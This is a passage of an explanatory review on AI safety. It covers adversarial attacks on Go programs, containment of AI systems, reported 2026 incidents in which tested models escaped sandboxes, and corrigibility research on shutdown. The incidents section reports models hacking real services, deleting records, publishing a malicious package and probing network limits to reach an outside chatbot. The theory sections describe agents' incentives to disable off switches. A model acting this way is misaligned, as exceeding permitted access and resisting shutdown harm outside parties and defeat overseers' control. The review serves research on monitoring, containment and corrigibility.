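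All three defences made KataGo-style programs less vulnerable to the attack Wang and colleagues had already published, but the more important test was against adversaries trained afterwards. The table gives the main results, with each attacker using 600 visits.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
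| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Same attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
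| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same attack | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Adversarial training means training a system on the attacks it should resist. Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the December 2023 version, and one of them found a flaw that didn't involve rings of stones. KataGo would give away two stones in a position where it needed to recapture one but couldn't, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position.

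Wu added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift attack's win rate had dropped from 91% to 0%, and the retrained cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then developed another cyclic attack, which used a larger, more oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The 9% in the table includes the compute used to train the older adversaries that this attack built on. The last stage of the attack's training took 293 GPU-days, or about 0.7% of what KataGo's training had used by then.

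Tseng and colleagues had an adversary and a victim take turns learning over nine rounds, instead of writing positions by hand. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the improved victim. The victims soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary they had practised on, and with a modest amount of search they also beat earlier adversaries.

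The last victim still lost most of its games to the ninth adversary at 4,096 visits. Every adversary in the series used some kind of ring. Human players would have found the differences between the rings subtle and all of them about equally easy to defend against, but the victims' training against one ring often did not carry over to the next. The separately trained attacker, which had never played the intermediate victims, also found a cyclic attack. The defence also weakened ordinary play, and the undefended KataGo from 2022 won 66% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits.

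Changing the network's architecture did not remove the vulnerability to cyclic attacks. KataGo's network was convolutional, so its layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points, which seemed a natural explanation for its errors about shapes that stretch across the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits of search, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained cyclic attack beat it 78% of the time at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only on convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

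The 467% in the last row is misleading because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, while the attacker's total includes the 2,223 that Wang and colleagues had already used to train the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the transformer's own training, which is still high compared with the other attacks. The result is good evidence that convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability, but it is weak evidence of how much compute people would need to attack a fully trained transformer.

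### Why Go looked like an easy case

Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to favour the defender. Go programs had been far better than people for years, whereas image classifiers and language models in 2024 still struggled to beat people on average. An opponent in Go can only place a stone or pass, which leaves much less room for attack than free text or images do. Because Go is a contest, playing well and resisting opponents should also be the same skill. And the defenders knew which weakness they had to fix, one simple enough to explain to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues concluded that greater average ability plus straightforward defences may not make systems robust, and that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended uses.

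One objection is that Go programs are trained in an unusual way, by playing against themselves. A program trained like this never meets an opponent with a different style, and it may settle into a way of playing that nothing in its training pushes it to change. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause once convolution is ruled out. In theory, idealised forms of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training can stop well short of that. Other methods, such as training against a varied population of opponents, might do better. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, also reports that self-play made attacks more damaging in small poker and grid games, but the attacker in that study could delete the victim's legal moves, which no Go opponent can do.

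A 2025 result makes self-play a less convincing explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks for full-sized Go on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Using 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, they estimated that the cyclic attack had about a 70% chance of success against the purely convolutional network. So the weakness can arise without self-play, perhaps because big rings are rare in human games too. If rarity is the problem, it should affect any system that learns from examples, which makes Tseng and colleagues' conclusion more plausible outside Go.

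The other network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers, cut the figure to about 24%. This is probably progress on the cyclic weakness, as Ju and colleagues say, but they tested the network against an existing attack. Wu's hand-made positions had also defeated the existing attack, and a retrained adversary soon overcame that defense.

The attacker in these experiments also had the advantage of moving last, because the defender's program stayed frozen while the attacker trained against it for as long as necessary. Defending against a known attack took much less computing power than finding one. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might therefore make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find ways to generate attacks with less computing power. They also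 mention continuing to update the defender while the attacker is still learning. Both approaches seem reasonable, but neither would help much with a system whose first serious failure is a disaster.

### More search, larger networks and longer reasoning

Extra search weakens the attacks, but only a little for the amount of search added. The original adversary's win rate against the undefended KataGo dropped from 97% at 4,096 visits to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, although Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two higher settings. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times as much search as 4,096, and a single move at that setting takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

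More search defended much better against some attacks than others. The separately trained adversary that beat the nine-round victim 81% of the time at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The gift attack also quickly became less effective. Wu explained why in a comment under *Beyond the board*, a summary of the work by Tseng and colleagues: the blunder is only two or three moves deep, so the search soon finds the consequences. Rings can take much longer to capture, and until the search reaches the capture, it relies on the same network that misjudges them. Against the strongest adversaries, none of the defended programs met the standard for inference-compute robustness.

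More training had not removed the weakness either. An early version of KataGo could beat other superhuman programs after 513 GPU-days of training. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as long, and it lost almost every game to their adversary. Greater strength may also change which flaws a program has. An adversary that could beat the 2022 network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one.

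It is unclear whether today's larger networks are more robust. KataGo's training site added a bigger and very strong network in April 2026, and a transformer-based design followed that summer. The game-analysis service AI Sensei reported in *Transformers are here* that the new design made fewer errors in complicated fights. That is an improvement in average performance, but nobody appears to have published an attack trained against either network. In the March interview, Wu said that KataGo now judged the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but that the underlying research problem remained unsolved. There are too many combinations of ring size, liberties and neighbouring groups to cover by adding examples, whereas people usually grasp the idea after seeing a few.

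Tseng and colleagues note that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to defeat them. Go offers only indirect evidence about whether greater size or longer reasoning will fix this. Reasoning for longer before answering is roughly like giving KataGo more visits. If the comparison holds, longer reasoning should help most with errors that become obvious after a few steps, and least when the model checks its answer using the same faulty judgment that produced it. Language models may have an advantage because a developer can describe a weakness to them in words, while KataGo can only learn about rings from examples.

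## Containment: keeping a system inside its test environment

The Go experiments put nobody at risk, because KataGo can only place a stone or pass. A general-purpose agent is harder to test safely. Its developers have to give it a computer to find out what it can do with one, and they may learn this only when it does something harmful. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines containment as preventing an AGI from tampering with its environment without permission, while keeping researchers' observations of the AGI trustworthy.

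The main example involves no deception, since at every step the AGI only does what its training rewarded. It learns to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and raise the score to the largest number the game can store, 2³¹ − 1. If the program that passes scores to the AGI can hold larger numbers, the AGI has a reason to look for bugs there too. By then it may be running code on an ordinary server, where it could discover the internet and other copies of the game with low scores.

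Babcock and colleagues define a container as software around the AGI that enforces the limits its developers rely on. It should block unintended channels in and out, most obviously the internet, and stop the AGI from altering logs. It should also include tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the AGI down and that the AGI can't remove. Researchers should be able to repeat any run exactly, return the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and keep experiments on the same machines from communicating. Disconnecting the network does little to meet most of these requirements. Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six, so they proposed several overlapping layers, with detectors to catch an AGI that had broken through one of them.

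Isolation makes a system less useful. An AGI that can only answer a few multiple-choice questions has little chance to talk anyone into releasing it, but it is also hard to study and of little use. Babcock and colleagues call a containment measure light if it takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium if it noticeably hampers the system or its development, and heavy if it severely hampers either. An off switch within easy reach is light, and the multiple-choice limit is heavy. They thought that AI researchers in 2016 neither needed nor would accept more than light measures, but that light measures would probably not be enough for an AGI that had shown it could improve itself. Most earlier proposals were heavy, and Babcock and colleagues doubted that competing projects would adopt them.

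### The argument from the halting problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues use a result from the mathematics of computation to argue that strict containment is impossible. They reason that people would need to know in advance whether a superintelligence's next action would harm anyone. Suppose a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), could tell them. For any program *R* and any data *D*, which might describe the whole world, the procedure would always finish and correctly determine whether running *R* on *D* would do harm.

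Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, *P*, that runs *T* on *I* in a way that cannot affect anything else, and then does something harmful.
3. If *T* stops on *I*, *P* goes on to do harm. If *T* runs forever, *P* never gets that far and does no harm.
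4. The procedure's answer about *P* therefore also tells us whether *T* stops on *I*.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can solve the halting problem for every program. If one could, somebody could use it to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if it ran forever and run forever if it stopped, which is a contradiction. So a procedure that solves the halting problem cannot exist, and neither can Harm. Alfonseca and colleagues add that, for similar reasons, no procedure can decide for every machine whether it is superintelligent.

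### What the proof leaves open

The proof is correct, but it only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. Particular programs can still be easy to judge. For example, a program that prints one word and stops is clearly harmless. The proof also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Developers could run only the programs that such a checker clears, though they would then refuse many harmless ones. Refusing every program would be safe but useless, so a cautious checker's practical value depends on how many useful programs it could approve.

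The argument applies equally to ordinary software, because the proof doesn't require *T* to be intelligent. If *P* deletes a file instead of doing harm, the same four steps show that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a file. Engineers still write programs that they can trust not to delete files. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that an AGI is harder to contain than ordinary software.

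Real computers also have finite memory, so the strict result doesn't apply to them. A closed, deterministic machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will run forever. Waiting that long is impractical, since even 1,000 bits give about 10³⁰¹ states. The obstacle for real computers is therefore the amount of computation that checking takes, which varies enormously between programs.

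Programmers can design systems to be easier to check. For example, a program with a fixed limit on its number of steps always stops, so nobody has to analyse it to find out whether it will. Babcock and colleagues recommend languages such as Rust, whose compiler rejects code that it can't show to be free of certain memory errors. They warn that this protection has gaps, because programs in these languages usually rely on libraries written in less safe ones.

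Frontier models are much harder to check than ordinary code, because nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do, and harm is far harder to define than a memory error. But a container that blocks every connection works without anyone having to predict the network's behaviour, and it is much simpler to inspect than the network. People would still read the output, and Babcock and colleagues expected a clever enough AGI to exploit that. They cite a role-playing experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played the AGI and persuaded the people playing its guards to let it out, even though they had money at stake.

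The proof is a good reason not to expect a universal detector of harm, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a well-built container would hold. The test environments that failed in 2026 had more ordinary faults.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a controlled environment. According to Fortune (2026), the models hacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models, and four other services. Nine days after the disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins by its Claude models. In September the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth case, from January, and revised the explanation of the first three. By then Anthropic had searched about 481 million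 records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access to the real internet. The instructions also didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

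Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company with the same name as the fictional target, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet, and broke into outside accounts. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. That may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

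Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. While doing this, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning.

In July Anthropic had largely accepted such statements and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the incidents would have been mistakes rather than misalignment. By September Anthropic thought it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible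 harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise it as real.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, no coordination between models, and no goal beyond the exercise. This is good evidence that a system can do serious damage without being deceptively aligned. However, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Tests of its internal activity also weakly suggested that it was sometimes less confident than it sounded. The model may therefore not have been fully honest about its beliefs, but that is very different from hiding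 a long-term goal.

A model's biased reasoning can mislead a safeguard even if the model is not trying to. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

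Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Meta had a similar case in August, again because an outside tester had misconfigured something, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website. These were ordinary engineering failures. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

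However, better isolation would not have changed how the models behave once they are connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

Newer models seem to be less reckless. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do to a real target.

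### OpenAI's pause and the 35-second halt

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. OpenAI also replaced live internet access in frontier training with an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web that models could search and browse, but a model found a way out of it on September 20.

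The model's task was to find obscure information by searching offline. When its searches failed, it tested its network restrictions and found a gap, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. It reached an outside chatbot, tested it with a simple question about France, and then sent it 18 requests for help with the task. Staff got an alert, but the automatic shutdown failed, and they stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause a suspected serious breach unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

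OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes. During the pause, it had teams of agents, built on its own best hacking models, search its research environment for weaknesses. According to an OpenAI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use without its monitors noticing. They did find previously unknown software flaws and ways out of virtual machines, the simulated computers that separate an agent from the real one. They also found a hidden way for agents to communicate, a danger that Babcock and colleagues had listed ten years earlier. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences and now runs such tests continuously.

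This procedure resembles the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, and it probably has the same weakness. Today's strongest model can reveal only the flaws it can find. The container will then have to hold the next model, which may find others.

OpenAI also made it easier to stop a model. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job that uses an agent must have an identification number from Control Room and an approved safety case, which is a structured argument that the job is safe enough to run. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A monitoring system can stop a job by having Control Room withdraw that permission. This can take up to 35 seconds because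 the software temporarily stores the results of recent permission checks to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects all requests.

OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. This is consistent with Babcock and colleagues' advice to put detection systems in outer layers, where an AGI would find them harder to get around. But the 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and work out whether it is real, which could be much longer.

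### What isolation costs

An OpenAI security engineer who posts anonymously on X said that nearly every post drew five to ten comments asking why the company did not simply disconnect its models from the internet. The engineer explained that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that separating data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefits were worth this burden for a company acting alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports both views and adds that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy.

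OpenAI's approach was less drastic than the one Adler had in mind, because it cut off only the models, not whole data centres. After the Hugging Face incident, it kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's testing agents later gained limited internet access through flaws they found in almost every one of these services. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the restrictions, but the flaws show how hard it is to make exceptions safely.

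The measures were still expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". Its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the models it watched, and the company says the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. On Babcock and colleagues' scale, these measures are medium containment. Adler's point about acting alone is strong, since a company that isolates its models bears all the expense and delay, while much of the benefit goes to other people whose systems the models might have attacked.

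OpenAI says its models do not need the live internet for training or for most evaluations. If so, working without it may be less disruptive in the long run than the switch itself. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said what those safeguards would be.

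According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI applies its strictest isolation only while a model is in development. Once its own staff start using the model, they can give it wider access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring. Developers therefore need to find out, while a model is still contained, how it will behave later. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5, partly because they had never included a hacking exercise that combined signs of a real target with a task that had no permitted solution.

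## Foundations: designing an agent that accepts being switched off

OpenAI's 35-second halt cuts a model off from outside, so it doesn't need the model's cooperation, but it works only as long as the model can't interfere. Researchers in agent foundations have asked whether people could design an agent with no reason to interfere.

Research on agent foundations covers several questions that ordinary engineering treats as settled. Decision theory studies what an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Work on logical uncertainty concerns facts that follow from logic but that an agent has no time to work out, such as a distant digit of π. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about such facts. Other researchers study agents that are part of the world they act on and so can be damaged, copied or rewritten. Critch valued the field more for what it teaches researchers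 than for its results. Its most practical topic is corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it.

### Why having a goal can be enough

An expected utility maximiser gives every possible outcome a number, its utility. It weights each utility by the outcome's probability and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a robot gets utility 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8, and disabling it is worth 1 if doing so doesn't hinder the delivery. The robot would then prefer to disable the switch even if it didn't fear death or dislike its owners, and it could do so in full view, without deceiving them.

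In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to remove this incentive. They wanted an agent that tolerates shutdown, does not manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures, and builds only agents that people can also correct. They focused on shutdown because it is the simplest form of correction.

This problem appears only when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the switch or talking its programmers out of using it, so years of safely switching off weaker systems are weak evidence of how stronger ones will behave. Soares and colleagues were not satisfied with penalties for bad behaviour, because an agent penalised for deception still has a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty doesn't cover. They wanted an agent designed never to look for such ways.

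### Making the agent indifferent

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, *U*ₙ, describes its normal work, and another, *U*ₛ, rewards shutting down. The obvious design uses *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ if somebody does, but the agent's behaviour depends on the size of the shutdown reward.

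Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the button has a 50% chance of being pressed. By giving up one unit of work, the agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%. Its expected utilities are then as follows.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

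The agent works to prevent a press if there is no reward, but with a reward of 20 it works to cause one, perhaps by behaving so badly that people press the button. Any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 would be safe here, but the range narrows as manipulation gets easier. The right reward also changes as the agent learns more. If it wins a lottery, for example, normal operation becomes more valuable and the old reward is too small.

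Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. After a first action *a*, an agent whose button has been pressed receives *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*), where

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*].

The expected utility of *a* is then E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*], whether or not a press follows. It doesn't depend on the probability of a press, so the agent won't give up any work to change that probability. Once somebody presses the button, *f*(*a*) is fixed and the agent can gain utility only by shutting down.

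Soares and colleagues found two serious failures. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take slightly more effort. Leaving that feature out lowers *U*ₛ, but *f* rises by the same amount, so the agent won't make even the smallest effort to keep its machines under control. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs.

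The other failure involves a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. Simply watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then, if the button hasn't been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so by the formula this plan is worth 10. The agent acts as if arranging to be shut down after a bad outcome could make that outcome less likely. In a less trivial setting, it might take wild gambles, or threaten damage so that people would shut it down whenever it lost.

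Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but the machinery problem seemed built into the method. They also pointed out that nobody had defined "shut down" for an agent halfway through a construction project, when stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried making the agent uncertain about its goal. Their robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it doesn't know exactly what they are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human switches it off, the robot learns that the action was probably bad.

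Suppose the action gains the human 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are then worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2;
- switching itself off: 0;
- deferring to a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. If the human instead makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only when *e* is below 0.4.

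That limit of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. If the action is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so deferring beats acting only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The human must be wrong less often than the robot would be if it simply acted. A robot certain that the action is good gets 10 by acting and 10 − 10*e* by deferring, so it loses by deferring unless the human is perfect, in which case it gains nothing. A robot certain that the action is bad does at least as well by switching itself off as by deferring.

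Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The example also shows how the safeguard weakens as systems improve. A robot that is 99% sure defers only to people who err less than 1% of the time. If its confidence is justified, the people it overrules may well want it to do so, and the main danger is that it is confident but wrong.

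*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the human and the AI each have private information. It also warns that the payoffs in such games may not capture everything the human cares about, so an AI that avoids shutdown to increase them could still cause harm.

### Carey's objection

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the robot's model of human wishes contains a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, and the robot thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

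The faulty robot still treats the human's orders as evidence about which of the two values is correct, but both look better than 1 to it, so no order can change its choice. The error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, and the human then gets −50. Even if the human got the maximum of 2 the rest of the time, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot treats a shutdown order like any other order.

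Carey instead proposed hard-coding the robot's response to that order. The human can then ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which gives an average of 0.9. This works until the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the switch operates.

The objection is strong because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, and the off-switch game relies on the robot's beliefs being right. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with an agent meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on a correct account of everything people value. OpenAI's permission check, which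 sits outside the model, follows much the same principle.

### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined how general the difficulty is by proving three theorems about agents that are not necessarily expected utility maximisers. The theorems' conclusions depend on their assumptions, as does the conclusion of the halting-problem argument against containment.

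The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. If the agent prefers what would happen without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one, and if it prefers what would happen after a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks one step ahead, wants better chances of the outcomes it prefers, and doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself.

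An agent with no preference about when it shuts down would be safe, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be like this. Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one. Because it prefers 3 facts in a long run to 2, it must also prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. By the same reasoning, each short-run result can tie with at most one long-run result, so the agent can be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to care when it shuts down.

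The third theorem shows that an agent willing to give up something now for a larger gain later will sometimes give up something now to control the button later. More patient agents will give up more. This is a problem for developers because an agent with no patience would be useless for almost any long task.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The second and third theorems assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption. For example, someone might always choose mint ice cream with chocolate chips over plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. Their preferences are incomplete, because if they regarded pistachio and plain mint as exactly equal, adding the chips would make them prefer the mint.

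Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, recommends training agents to have such gaps between all runs of different lengths. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent. Preference here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

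With some further conditions, POST makes an agent neutral, meaning it won't accept a loss to change how long it runs. Suppose an agent has equal chances of a short run worth 4 points and a long run worth 10. By giving up one point, it could raise the chance of the long run to 90%. This would raise its expected score from 7 to 8.4, so an expected utility maximiser would do it. A neutral agent compares only runs of equal length. It would get 3 instead of 4 in a short run and 9 instead of 10 in a long one, so it doesn't change the odds.

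This approach could work even if the agent's other goals are bad. A neutral agent that cares only about making paperclips would still not give up anything to avoid shutdown. Thornley also expects neutrality to be easier to train than good values, because developers can measure the length of a run exactly. One worry is that an agent with gaps in its preferences could make a series of trades and end up paying for something it could have had for free, which might give it a reason to fill the gaps. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it.

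### Tests on small models

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested the idea on very simple agents that collected coins on a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026) then used neural networks, including two small language models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training puts an agent through the same situation 32 times and reduces its reward whenever it repeats a run length. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then perform as well as possible within it.

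The language models trained on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Cullen and colleagues then gave them 500 new prompts of the same kind, and 500 of a different kind in which a model could make a longer run more likely. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length, as in the example above.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
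| Average probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The results in the lower two rows are more impressive because the models had not trained on choices of that kind, but a 30% chance of giving something up to influence shutdown is still far too high for a last line of defence. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a smaller Llama model, training cut the rate of influencing a human overseer from 91% to 47%. These results also come from answers to written questions, and nobody has yet shown that a capable agent working for hours on a real computer would stay neutral. Cullen and colleagues plan tests in more realistic environments.

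The old problem of successors also remains. One of the researchers conceded to a reader that POST does not guarantee that an agent won't create subagents that resist shutdown. The researcher argued, however, that exact copies would also be neutral, that making a different kind of agent would probably require a training process people could notice, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide that process.

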